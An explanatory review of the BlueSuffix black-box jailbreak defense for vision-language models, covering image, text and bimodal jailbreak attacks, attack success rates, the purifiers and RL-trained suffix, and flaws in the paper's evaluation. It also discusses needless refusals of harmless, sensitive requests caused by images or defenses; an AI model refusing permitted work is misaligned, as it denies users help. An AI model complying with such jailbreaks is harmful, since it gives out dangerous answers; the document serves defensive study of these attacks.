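# BlueSuffix: a black-box defense of vision-language models against jailbreaks

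## Jailbreaks through images and text, and what an outside defender can do

BlueSuffix defends vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text, against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model give a harmful answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Before a user's input reaches the VLM, BlueSuffix cleans the image, rewrites the text and appends a short suffix written by a small language model. The VLM itself is unchanged. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested BlueSuffix on three open models (LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP) and on Google's commercial Gemini.

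Yunhan Zhao, Lin Luo, Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the BlueSuffix paper with Xiang Zheng of City University of Hong Kong and Yige Li of Singapore Management University. They posted a first version on 28 October 2024 and a revision on 12 February 2025, then presented the paper as a poster on 24 April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

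VLMs more recent than those in that paper are still vulnerable, though to very different degrees. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 16 of them on the same 16,320 attack inputs. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 2.17% of the inputs and GLM-4.6V to 78.38%.

### How a picture reaches the language model

Vo (2026), in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a VLM into an image encoder, a language model and a connector that joins them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the connector is a single trainable matrix that multiplies each image vector to produce a vector of the same size as those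 for words. The language model then handles image and text as one sequence.

It produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With v for the image, t for the text and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

$$p(y \mid v, t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid v, t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Every factor in this product depends on the image v, so whoever controls the image has some influence over every word of the answer, even if the text is plain.

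Images also give an attacker far more possible inputs than text does. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) calculates the difference for MiniGPT-4, where an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. Such an image can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ forms, whereas 32 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10¹²⁸. Pixel values are also nearly continuous, so an attacker can shift them by tiny amounts and follow the effect, while changing a word is always a jump. In the paper's comparison, searching for a harmful text took roughly 12 times as much computation as searching for a harmful image.

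The other weakness comes from training. Developers usually start with a language model that already refuses harmful text, then attach an image encoder. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, suspect that the data for this second stage typically contain no safety examples, so the model never learns to refuse when a harmful prompt comes with a relevant picture. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports a result that fits this account. Across several open VLMs, those with a larger gap between their representations of images and text answered harmful prompts more readily. The gap appeared in pretraining and persisted through fine-tuning. This is a correlation over a handful of models, but it suggests why refusals learned in text carry over so poorly to images.

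How much a picture helps an attacker depends mostly on what it shows. When Liu and colleagues paired harmful questions with unrelated pictures, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to about 5.1% of questions on illegal activity and 2.3% on hate speech. Related pictures raised both rates sharply. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. A blank image raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.19 percentage points compared with no image, and a picture of an authorization document raised it by 12.96 points.

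### Attacks on the image, the text or both

Image attacks either lay a faint pattern over an ordinary picture or put the harmful topic into the picture as a drawing or lettering. Text attacks change only the request, by adding strings of characters or rewording it to look innocent. Bimodal attacks change both the image and the text.

Text attacks matter for VLMs because a VLM inherits the weaknesses of the language model inside it. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) paired text jailbreaks that had worked on language models with blank images, random noise, natural photographs and generated pictures. The jailbreaks worked on the 10 open VLMs tested, regardless of the image. A defense that only cleans images would not stop these attacks.

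Whether harmful requests work better through text or images seems to vary from model to model. For the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 41.01% harmful answers to plain text questions and 71.52% when the key phrase appeared as lettering in the picture. Wang and colleagues, who moved the whole instruction into the picture, saw the rate fall from 50.70% to 40.59% across their 16 models. The two studies used different set-ups, so their figures do not contradict each other, but a defender who does not know the target model well has little reason to guard only one channel.

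BlueSuffix trains its suffix generator on the Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt (BAP) attack, which is also the hardest attack in its tests. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (2024) introduced BAP, arguing that attacks on the image alone fall short against models that fuse image and text before they answer. BAP adds a perturbation to the image that works for many different requests, and uses a language model to reword the request. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), classes such attacks as composite jailbreaks, which spread the harmful intent over two channels so that a filter on either one catches too little of it.

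The image half of BAP requires access to a model's parameters (white-box access). Google does not publish Gemini's parameters, so Zhao and colleagues made their attack images on the three open models and then used them against Gemini.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker and the defender know and what each may do. Zhao and colleagues assume that the defender has only black-box access to the target model, the VLM being protected. The defender can send inputs and read outputs but cannot access the parameters. A company that builds a product on somebody else's hosted model is in this position. The defender gets one chance to clean each input before the target answers, and harmless requests must still receive proper answers. Attackers may have white-box access to the target or to a similar model, but they prepare their inputs independently of the defense.

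The two sides pull the same quantity in opposite directions. The attacker looks for an altered image v′ and an altered text t′ that make a harmful answer y* as probable as possible:

$$\max_{v',\,t'} \; \log p(y^{*} \mid v', t')$$

The defender looks for a cleaning procedure D, which takes the altered pair and returns a new pair, that makes the same answer as improbable as possible:

$$\min_{D} \; \log p\big(y^{*} \mid D(v', t')\big)$$

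Here p is the probability that the target model assigns to an answer, as in the product above. The logarithm turns that product into a sum and preserves the ordering, so a higher value always means a more probable harmful answer.

A black-box defender often cannot compute p in the defender's formula, because it sees finished answers but no probabilities. It therefore needs an outside judgment of whether an answer was harmful. The formula also needs a separate condition that harmless requests get through, because a defense that replaced every input with a blank page would satisfy the formula.

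That condition is harder to check than it looks, because the picture alone can change how cautious a model is. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to requests, leaving the text unchanged and using no defense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from refusing 12 of 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests to refusing 63, and GPT-4o mini went from 12 to 46. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. On plainly neutral instructions from AlpacaEval, refusal rates changed by 2 points or less for three of the four hosted models. BlueSuffix also took its harmless test requests from AlpacaEval, and a test of that kind can miss most of the added refusals for users who ask about subjects such as privacy or self-harm. Evaluations should also compare a defense with the undefended model on the same image and text, so that they don't attribute refusals caused by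 the image to the defense.

The assumption most favorable to the defender is that attackers ignore the defense. This is reasonable for jailbreaks that circulate ready-made, but much less so for a defense with public code, since anyone can run its cleaning steps and keep the inputs that survive them. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defense adaptive, and BlueSuffix tests one variant.

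### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attack inputs that produce a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 97 questions about illegal activity. When the key phrase was written in the image, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model gave harmful answers to 77 of them, an ASR of 79.4%. A defense that reduced the 77 to 10 would lower the ASR to 10.3%, an improvement of 69.1 percentage points.

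With thousands of answers to label, another language model, called the judge, generally decides which ones count as harmful. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It receives the intention behind the request and the target's answer, then returns 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. The same judge supplied the reward for training the suffix generator, so the generator was trained to do well on the judge that later scored it.

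The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate (ASR) as much as the choice of model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' ranking. Wang and colleagues used another criterion: GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counted as a success. It is therefore safest to compare ASRs within a single set-up rather than across papers.

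ASR may also be low because the model doesn't understand the attack. Liu and colleagues noticed that some models seemed safe because they misread the text in the image or just described the picture, so the team also reported how often models explicitly refused. A defense that rewrites inputs could likewise lower ASR by garbling them.

Results also depend on the set of questions. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that newer models still answer some questions from one widely used set even without an attack, possibly because current safety policies no longer forbid all of them.

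BlueSuffix's evaluation rests mainly on two sets. One is MM-SafetyBench, by Liu and colleagues, which has 1,680 questions in 13 topics, written by GPT-4 from descriptions of prohibited uses. Each question comes with three pictures, for a total of 5,040 pairs. Some of the questions are not dangerous in the ordinary sense. Under the benchmark's rules, a safe answer about political lobbying or government decisions expresses no political opinion, and a safe answer to a legal, financial or health question states that the model lacks certification and warns about risk. These five topics make up 708 of the 1,680 questions, and they dominate the average. With text alone, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 had a mean ASR of about 88% on them and about 11% on the other eight. Zhao and colleagues gave their judge a more general instruction, about malice, safety standards and ethical principles, so it may well have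 passed some answers that the benchmark's own rules would fail.

RedTeam-2K, the question set behind Luo and colleagues' benchmark, has 2,000 harmful questions under 16 safety policies. Its makers drew them from eight sources, including older collections, handwritten questions and questions that GPT generated, and filtered out near-duplicates. Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator only on MM-SafetyBench, so RedTeam-2K can show whether the defense carries over to unseen questions. The test is fair, since MM-SafetyBench is not among the eight sources, but it is fairly easy. The makers of both sets took their topics largely from the usage policies of OpenAI and of Meta's Llama 2, and the subjects overlap a good deal even where the questions differ.

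### What defenses lacked in 2024

An outside defender already had some simple options. Liu and colleagues put a fixed sentence before every question, telling the model to refuse if the question was unsafe. On a 168-question version of their benchmark, this cut the ASR of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model from 77.33% to 15.68%. It helped other models much less, which Liu and colleagues attributed to those models' weaker grasp of instructions.

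Zhao and colleagues also criticized the defenses of the time more broadly. Many protected only the image or only the text. Some checked both but could only detect and reject suspicious inputs, so they could turn away a clumsy but harmless request. Others made the model less useful on ordinary requests.

BlueSuffix argues that cleaning the image and the text separately is not enough, because the harm in a bimodal jailbreak can lie in their combination. Many MM-SafetyBench questions refer to something in the picture without naming it, so a program that rewrites the text without seeing the picture cannot tell what it is. To catch such cases, a defense needs information about how the image and text act together, which a black-box defender can get only from the target model's answers.

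## Building the defense: two purifiers and a trained suffix

BlueSuffix draws on the target model's answers only during training, to learn which suffixes work. In use, it does not consult the target beforehand.

In an invented example, a user uploads a holiday photograph with a faint pattern laid over it and asks how to hide income from the tax office, presenting the question as research for a novel. The image purifier returns a photograph that looks almost the same but no longer carries a working attack pattern. The text purifier returns a longer version of the question, with a note that it may be a request for help with tax evasion. The suffix generator then adds a short reminder to consider the law. LLaVA receives only the purified photograph and the final text and, if the defense works, refuses and explains why.

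### The image purifier

The image purifier is DiffPure, which *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced to protect image classifiers. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure starts from a partly noisy copy of the user's image instead of pure noise.

The first half of the process adds noise in S small steps. With x₀ for the uploaded image v′, each step computes

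$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,x_{s-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\epsilon_s, \qquad s = 1, \dots, S$$

Here ε_s is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution, and α_s, a number slightly below 1, sets how much of the picture the step keeps. The steps combine into a single formula, so a program can jump straight to the noisy image:

$$x_S = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,v' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_S$$

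The second half runs backwards from x̂_S = x_S. At each step the trained network f, with parameters θ, removes some of the noise:

$$\hat x_{s-1} = f_\theta(\hat x_s, s), \qquad s = S, \dots, 1$$

The last result, x̂₀, goes to the target model.

To see why this disrupts a faint perturbation, suppose that pixel values run from −1 to 1 and an attacker has raised one pixel from 0.50 to 0.56. With ᾱ = 0.8, the formula shrinks the clean value to 0.447 and the attacked value to 0.501, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.447, about eight times the remaining gap. If the random draw is −0.70, the attacked pixel ends up at 0.188. A clean pixel would end up there with a draw of −0.58, which is about as likely, so it is almost impossible to tell from the noisy value whether anyone tampered with the pixel. Large shapes survive the same noise because the network can average it out over many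 neighboring pixels. The network mostly replaces fine patterns with what ordinary photographs would show.

The amount of noise is a compromise. Nie and colleagues proved that as noise increases, the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. But their upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original also grows with the noise, and too much noise erases the subject of the picture. On a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), they mostly used about 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and 0.15 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues give no value for S, so anyone rebuilding BlueSuffix from the paper has to choose one.

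Purification can protect a model even when it moves an attacked image further from the clean one. In one CIFAR-10 test in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025), purification increased the distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. The paper attributes the protection to two effects. First, if the random noise stays the same, purification brings similar images closer together, shrinking a neighborhood of radius 1.00 to 0.24. An attacked copy and a clean copy then come out nearly alike, although neither matches the original. Second, the randomness makes it harder for an attacker to calculate how to change the pixels.

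That second effect made DiffPure look stronger than it was. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier under attack. Yuezhang and Wei cite two later estimates of about 46%, and one of 16.8% from a test that removed the randomness. The attackers in all these tests had white-box access and knew about the purifier. BlueSuffix assumes attackers who don't take the purifier into account, and DiffPure does much better against them.

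*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) also tested DiffPure on two VLMs. Purification restored the models' scores for describing attacked images to roughly the level for clean images. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, DiffPure did worse than JPEG-DL, a simpler defense based on image compression, probably because DiffPure smooths away fine detail. Users who upload receipts or screenshots could therefore get worse answers even without an attack.

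The image purifier treats large lettering and drawings as part of the scene and largely preserves them. If an attacker writes the harmful topic across the picture, for example, the text purifier and the suffix have to deal with the attack.

Nie and colleagues' description of DiffPure is a better guide for rebuilding the purifier than the one in the BlueSuffix appendix. Zhao and colleagues describe DiffPure's denoiser there as a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned on pairs of clean and attacked images, but CLIP's encoder turns pictures into vectors and cannot produce pictures. Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that other groups had already trained without attacked images. Of the three they used, the ImageNet model, which handles photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, seems the best fit for general uploads.

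### The text purifier

The text purifier is a general-purpose language model with a fixed instruction. Zhao and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o and a much smaller open model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The procedure never calculates how probable a harmful answer is, so the rewriting depends entirely on how well the model follows the instruction.

The instruction presents the task as a sentence-rewriting exercise. The model first decides whether the request could conceal a security or ethical risk. If not, it returns the text unchanged. If so, it identifies the risk and considers whether the request is disguised, for example as an educational question. It then rewrites the request, which should help another language model recognize the problem and refuse.

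The first step is a form of detection, although Zhao and colleagues stress that BlueSuffix is not a detector of malicious prompts, since it helps the target model recognize the harm for itself. BlueSuffix indeed never blocks a request, and the target makes the final decision. But false alarms still matter, because the purifier rewrites flagged requests to encourage a refusal. For example, it might flag a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is dangerous, making the target more likely to refuse. When the purifier misses an attack, the text goes to the suffix generator unchanged.

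Rewriting can also make an attack more likely to succeed. In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues describe requests that the target model identified as harmful but answered, with a disclaimer, after the purifier had rewritten them. They say this is why a defense sometimes does worse than no defense on financial advice. On that topic, the ASR of MiniGPT-4 under the BAP attack was 4.19% without a defense, 7.19% with BlueSuffix, and 0.60% with DiffPure alone.

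The choice of language model for the text purifier made little difference on average. The table gives the ASR of the full defense with each of the two models, under BAP on MM-SafetyBench.

| Target model | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4.65% | 4.98% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.37% | 6.16% |
| Gemini (attack images made on LLaVA) | 0.47% | 0.72% |
| Gemini (attack images made on MiniGPT-4) | 0.30% | 0.27% |

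Results for individual topics vary more. On LLaVA, the ASR for hate speech was 7.36% with GPT-4o and 0.61% with Llama, while for malware it was 9.09% with GPT-4o and 15.91% with Llama. Some of this variation may be chance, since Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs. Still, a company that does not want to send its users' text to an outside provider seems to lose little by running the small model itself.

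To check whether the rewritten text kept its meaning, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each original MM-SafetyBench question with its final version, including the suffix. The average score was 4.82 out of 5 with GPT-4o as purifier and 4.87 with Llama. But the scale is lenient. They told the grader to look for any significant overlap and to give the full 5 points if the main idea or context was similar to the original's. "How do people hide income from the tax office?" and "What are the penalties for hiding income from the tax office?" could score 5, although they call for different answers. The test also used only harmful questions, for which some change of meaning is welcome. We can therefore learn little from the scores about what happens to harmless requests.

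### Training the suffix generator

The suffix generator is a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes the rewritten request and adds a fixed number of tokens to the end, though the paper does not say how many. According to Zhao and colleagues, the suffixes act as hints or reminders when a request is harmful and steer the target toward a useful answer when it is harmless.

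Untrained GPT-2 would simply carry on with the text in some plausible way. It has to learn which continuations lead to safe answers, and a black-box target offers no gradients, the calculations that would show how to change each word. Zhao and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a score. They prepared attack inputs with BAP from MM-SafetyBench questions, and ran each image and text through the purifiers, which stay fixed throughout. Training then repeats five steps:

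1. The generator receives a purified request and writes a suffix.
2. LLaVA receives the purified image, the request and the suffix, and answers.
3. The judge labels the answer, which earns a reward of 1 if it is benign and 0 if it is harmful.
4. A program compares the generator with an unchanged copy of GPT-2 and subtracts a penalty if the two have drifted apart.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters so that suffixes with high scores become more likely.

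In the third step, the algorithm printed in the paper sets the reward equal to the judge's output. But the judge outputs 1 for harmful answers, so following the algorithm literally would train the generator to provoke them. A working program has to use one minus the judge's label as the reward.

For the last step, Zhao and colleagues chose Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far a model can move in one update. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the new version of the generator and under the version that wrote it. It also estimates the advantage A, which is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. In its standard form, PPO maximizes the average of

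$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.2, a successful token that had a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. One lucky suffix cannot take over the generator in a single update.

The batch size was 32. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping once the expected safety score, the average reward, exceeds 0.95, which took about 300 epochs. It is unclear what counts as an epoch. Those 300 epochs would require 504,000 answers from LLaVA and as many labels from the judge if each is a pass over all 1,680 questions, but only 9,600 of each if an epoch is one batch.

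### What the reward leaves out

PPO keeps each update small, but many small updates can still carry the generator a long way from ordinary GPT-2. The penalty in the fourth step limits that total drift. With t̂ for the rewritten text, u for the suffix and y for the target's answer, the full training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat t)}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid \hat t)\big)$$

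Here π is the generator, π_ref is the unchanged copy of GPT-2 and R is the reward. The first term is the expected reward, in other words the probability of a benign answer. The second is the KL divergence between the two models' suffixes, multiplied by a weight β:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{u} \pi(u \mid \hat t)\, \ln \frac{\pi(u \mid \hat t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u \mid \hat t)}$$

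An invented example shows how the penalty can decide between two generators. Generator A always writes the same blunt warning, which GPT-2 would produce once in 1,000 attempts. Its KL divergence is ln 1000, or 6.91, and 98% of the target's answers are benign. Generator B writes various mild reminders that together make up a fifth of what GPT-2 would write, in the same proportions as GPT-2. Its KL divergence is ln 5, or 1.61, and 93% of the answers are benign. With β = 0.02, A scores 0.98 − 0.138 = 0.842 and B scores 0.93 − 0.032 = 0.898, so training favors B. With β = 0.005, A scores 0.945 and B scores 0.922, so training favors A. The scores are equal at a β of about 0.009. Zhao and colleagues do not report the value they used.

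The choice matters because the reward measures only safety. All the training requests are harmful, so a suffix that made the target refuse everything would earn the full reward each time. In the objective, only the KL penalty offsets this reward, and it measures how unusual a suffix is for GPT-2, not how the target treats harmless users. A phrase that GPT-2 often writes could therefore cause many needless refusals and incur almost no penalty. The stopping rule has the same gap because it also depends only on safety.

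Zhao and colleagues rely partly on the purifiers to limit this damage. They write that a generator trained on unpurified attacks also defends well but disturbs harmless requests more, though they give no figures. Presumably purification weakens the attacks, so the generator can learn less forceful suffixes. A more direct remedy would be to mix harmless requests into the training data and reward the generator when the target model answers them properly.

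### Does the generator learn from images?

The suffix generator receives only text, although Zhao and colleagues present it as the component that uses image and text together. One user might ask "Can I mix these?" with a photograph of flour and sugar, and another might ask the same with a photograph of two cleaning products. If the text purifier leaves the question unchanged, the generator receives the same input in both cases and cannot tailor the suffix to the picture.

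Images can influence the suffix generator only through training. LLaVA's answers depend on the image and the reward depends on the answers, so the generator may learn which suffixes work for the kinds of images that usually accompany a certain text. For instance, it might learn to add a reminder to check the image for danger. The target model receives both the image and the text, so such a reminder could help it connect them. This benefit is plausible but much weaker than the paper's phrase "bimodal gradients" suggests, because no gradient passes from the image to the generator.

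The paper's evidence for cross-modal learning is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Using 50 purified attack inputs, Zhao and colleagues estimated the mutual information between parts of the input and LLaVA's answer. The estimate was 1.4093 for the image, 2.7756 for the text and 4.3667 for both together. Adding the suffix raised the combined estimate to 4.4728, which they call strong evidence that the generator improves the use of cross-modal information.

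A rise of this kind is what anyone should expect. Write V for the image, T for the text, U for the suffix and Y for the answer. The chain rule for mutual information states that

$$I(V, T, U; Y) = I(V, T; Y) + I(U; Y \mid V, T)$$

The last term measures how much the suffix reveals about the answer once the image and text are known. It is never negative, so adding a variable cannot lower the true mutual information. Random phrases would also raise it if they affected the wording of the answers. The chain rule assumes the same set of answers on both sides. If Zhao and colleagues instead compared answers generated with and without the suffix, the figure could rise or fall, but a rise would still not show that the suffix helps the target use the image.

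The measurement is also fragile because the increase of 0.1061, or 2.4%, comes from only 50 inputs and is reported without a margin of error. Zhao and colleagues selected inputs that LLaVA answered safely both with and without the suffix, so the test excludes every case in which the suffix prevented a harmful answer.

A better test would be to train a second generator the same way, but with a blank image in place of every picture, and then test both against the same bimodal attacks. If the generator trained with real pictures achieved a clearly lower ASR, it must have learned something from them.

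## Checking the authors' results

Zhao and colleagues tested BlueSuffix on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using six attacks. The Visual Adversarial Attack and the image Jailbreaking Prompt change only the image, GCG and AutoDAN change only the text, and BAP changes both. The sixth, the "vanilla attack", pairs the original harmful question with an ordinary picture, so it measures how often a model answers without being tricked.

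GPT-4o judged the answers in training and in the tests, and it was also the text purifier in the main experiments, so a blind spot in it could affect both the defense and its score. The only outside check is Google's Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. LLaVA's answers averaged 0.075 under the vanilla attack, 0.201 under BAP, and 0.027 under BAP with BlueSuffix. The GPT-4o results point in the same direction. But polite instructions for committing fraud would probably score low too, and Zhao and colleagues consider the scorer too lenient to judge jailbreaks.

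### Bimodal attacks on MM-SafetyBench

The main test applies the BAP attack to the questions in MM-SafetyBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with no defense, with each of two simpler defenses, with both combined, and with BlueSuffix. "Fixed prompt" is a standard safety instruction placed before the request. The attack images for Gemini came from LLaVA.

| Target model | No defense | DiffPure | Fixed prompt | DiffPure + fixed prompt | BlueSuffix |
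|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 61.02% | 32.47% | 28.36% | 11.84% | 4.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62.26% | 22.83% | 21.42% | 16.07% | 9.37% |
| InstructBLIP | 58.48% | 25.25% | 22.68% | 19.29% | 6.78% |
| Gemini | 40.98% | 2.73% | 2.22% | 2.92% | 0.47% |

These are averages over 13 topics, each with equal weight. Converted back to question counts, they mean that LLaVA gave harmful answers to 987 of 1,680 questions without a defense and to 75 with BlueSuffix, a difference too large to be due to chance.

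The average also understates both the danger and the improvement, because it includes the five topics on politics and professional advice. LLaVA's mean ASR fell from 87.0% to 5.8% on the other eight topics, which include fraud, malware and physical harm, but only from 19.4% to 2.9% on those five. GPT-4o evidently accepted most answers on those five topics, since it labeled only 4.3% of them harmful under the vanilla attack, far below the rate under the benchmark's own rules.

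On Gemini, simpler methods achieve most of BlueSuffix's reduction in ASR. DiffPure alone lowers ASR by 38.25 percentage points, compared with 40.51 for BlueSuffix, and the fixed prompt alone does slightly better than DiffPure. Either one brings Gemini's ASR close to the 1.88% it has under the vanilla attack. BlueSuffix still improves on both, but Gemini gives harmful answers to 8 of 1,680 questions with BlueSuffix and 44 with DiffPure, so a company protecting a similar model would have to decide whether preventing 36 more harmful answers justifies using two extra language models.

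### What each component contributes

An ablation removes parts of a system to see what each one does. The results for LLaVA under BAP are below, alongside those for the financial-advice topic because they are so different.

| Components in use | ASR, average of 13 topics | ASR, financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02% | 4.19% |
| Image purifier | 32.47% | 0.00% |
| Text purifier | 22.44% | 19.76% |
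| Suffix generator | 22.63% | – |
| Text purifier + suffix generator | 15.42% | 12.57% |
| Text purifier + image purifier | 18.19% | 11.38% |
| Image purifier + suffix generator | 19.77% | 2.40% |
| All three | 4.65% | 2.40% |

The image purifier lowers the average by only 4.25 points when added to the text purifier and by 2.86 when added to the suffix generator, but by 10.77 when added to both. This is partly because each pair of components leaves some topics badly exposed. With the image purifier and the suffix but without the text purifier, LLaVA still gave harmful answers to 54.68% of questions on privacy violations and 52.78% of those on physical harm. With both purifiers but no suffix, the rate for malware was 47.73%. The full defense brought the rate below 10% on all three topics.

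The ablation probably exaggerates the effect of each purifier. The generator was trained only on inputs that both purifiers had cleaned, so switching one off gives it inputs unlike its training data. Some of the resulting failures come from that mismatch rather than from the loss of the purifier's protection. Retraining the generator for each combination would be fairer.

Removing the generator itself does not have this problem, since the purifiers stay the same. On top of both purifiers, the generator contributes a solid 13.54 points on LLaVA, the model it trained with, but less on MiniGPT-4 (5.57) and Gemini (1.38).

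It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from training. On LLaVA, DiffPure reached 11.84% with the fixed prompt and 18.19% with the text purifier, so a standard warning that is free to produce worked better with the image purifier than a rewrite by GPT-4o. On MiniGPT-4 and Gemini, the rewrite was slightly better. Zhao and colleagues did not test both purifiers with a fixed warning in place of the trained suffix. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the reinforcement learning was necessary or whether almost any reminder would have worked.

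Financial advice is the clearest failure. The undefended LLaVA gave harmful answers to 7 of the 167 questions, and the text purifier alone raised this to 33. It also raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 4.19% to 20.96%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the rewriting, which draws answers with a disclaimer. They describe the rewritten texts as more detailed, with many questions around the key concepts, and a model might start answering those. The suffix and the image purifier reverse most of the increase, but the full defense does no better on this topic than the version without the text purifier, so here the rewriting adds a step without improving safety.

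### Which questions the generator trained on

In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues write that they trained the generator only on BAP attacks from the financial-advice topic, but in the final version they write that they used all 13 topics. Yet the results that appear in both versions are identical to the second decimal, including the averages, the ablation, the transfer tests and the test on harmless requests.

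A generator trained on different data would produce different suffixes, and at least a few of the 1,680 answers would change, so the shared figures almost certainly come from a single generator. Either one of the descriptions of the training data is wrong, or the authors trained a new generator for the added experiments and kept the old numbers for the rest. The final version doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the project page doesn't mention training topics.

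If the generator trained on all 13 topics, the main test reused its training questions, and the 4.65% measures how well it learned them. If it trained on financial advice alone, 1,513 of the 1,680 test questions were new to it, and the result would be much more impressive.

The second possibility fits poorly with the ablation. With both purifiers and no suffix, LLaVA gave harmful answers to only 19 of the 167 financial questions. The generator would therefore have received the full reward almost nine times out of ten from the start. That would have left it little to learn, and what it did learn would have had to transfer to malware and fraud. Training on all topics also fits the stopping rule, since an ASR of 4.65% corresponds to an average safety score of about 0.953, just above the 0.95 at which training could stop. This evidence is circumstantial, because the score on financial advice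 alone, 0.976, also passes the threshold.

It is safer to treat the MM-SafetyBench figures as results on questions BlueSuffix was trained on. On that reading, the comparison with other defenses is less even, because DiffPure and the fixed prompt had no such training.

### New questions and other attacks

RedTeam-2K is the better test because its questions were new to the generator under either description. In the table, "Plain" means the vanilla attack, and the Gemini row again uses attack images made on LLaVA.

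| Target model | Plain, no defense | Plain, BlueSuffix | BAP, no defense | BAP, BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 33.80% | 8.00% | 80.20% | 7.05% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.15% | 16.95% | 82.20% | 14.90% |
| InstructBLIP | 30.05% | 10.10% | 77.05% | 9.60% |
| Gemini | 3.25% | 2.40% | 52.95% | 2.50% |

On their project page, Zhao and colleagues advertise reductions in attack success rate of about 70% for open models and 50% for commercial ones. Both figures are percentage points, and both come from RedTeam-2K, the question set with the larger drops. On MM-SafetyBench, the reductions are 52 to 56 points for the open models and about 40 for Gemini. As a share of successful attacks, the reduction for LLaVA on RedTeam-2K is about 91%, which is larger than advertised.

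The defense clearly works on unseen questions. Zhao and colleagues report no ablation on RedTeam-2K and no other defenses for comparison, so it is unclear how much the generator contributes. The purifiers, which need no training on harmful questions, may account for most of the effect.

With BlueSuffix in place, plain harmful requests succeed slightly more often than BAP attacks on all three open models. The gaps are small enough to be chance (339 questions against 298 on MiniGPT-4, 160 against 141 on LLaVA), but they suggest that BlueSuffix removes the attack's advantage and leaves some of the underlying weakness. On MiniGPT-4 it prevents only about two in five of the harmful answers to plain requests, and someone with no knowledge of jailbreaks who asks a harmful question would still get a harmful answer about one time in six.

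The final version gives 2.90% and 2.55% for plain requests to Gemini with BlueSuffix, in addition to the 2.40% in the table. The two extra figures are supposed to correspond to attack images made on different models, but plain requests use no attack images. The three figures therefore look like three runs of the same test, and they are the only indication in the results of how much the numbers vary by chance. They differ by at most half a point, which is about what one would expect with 2,000 questions.

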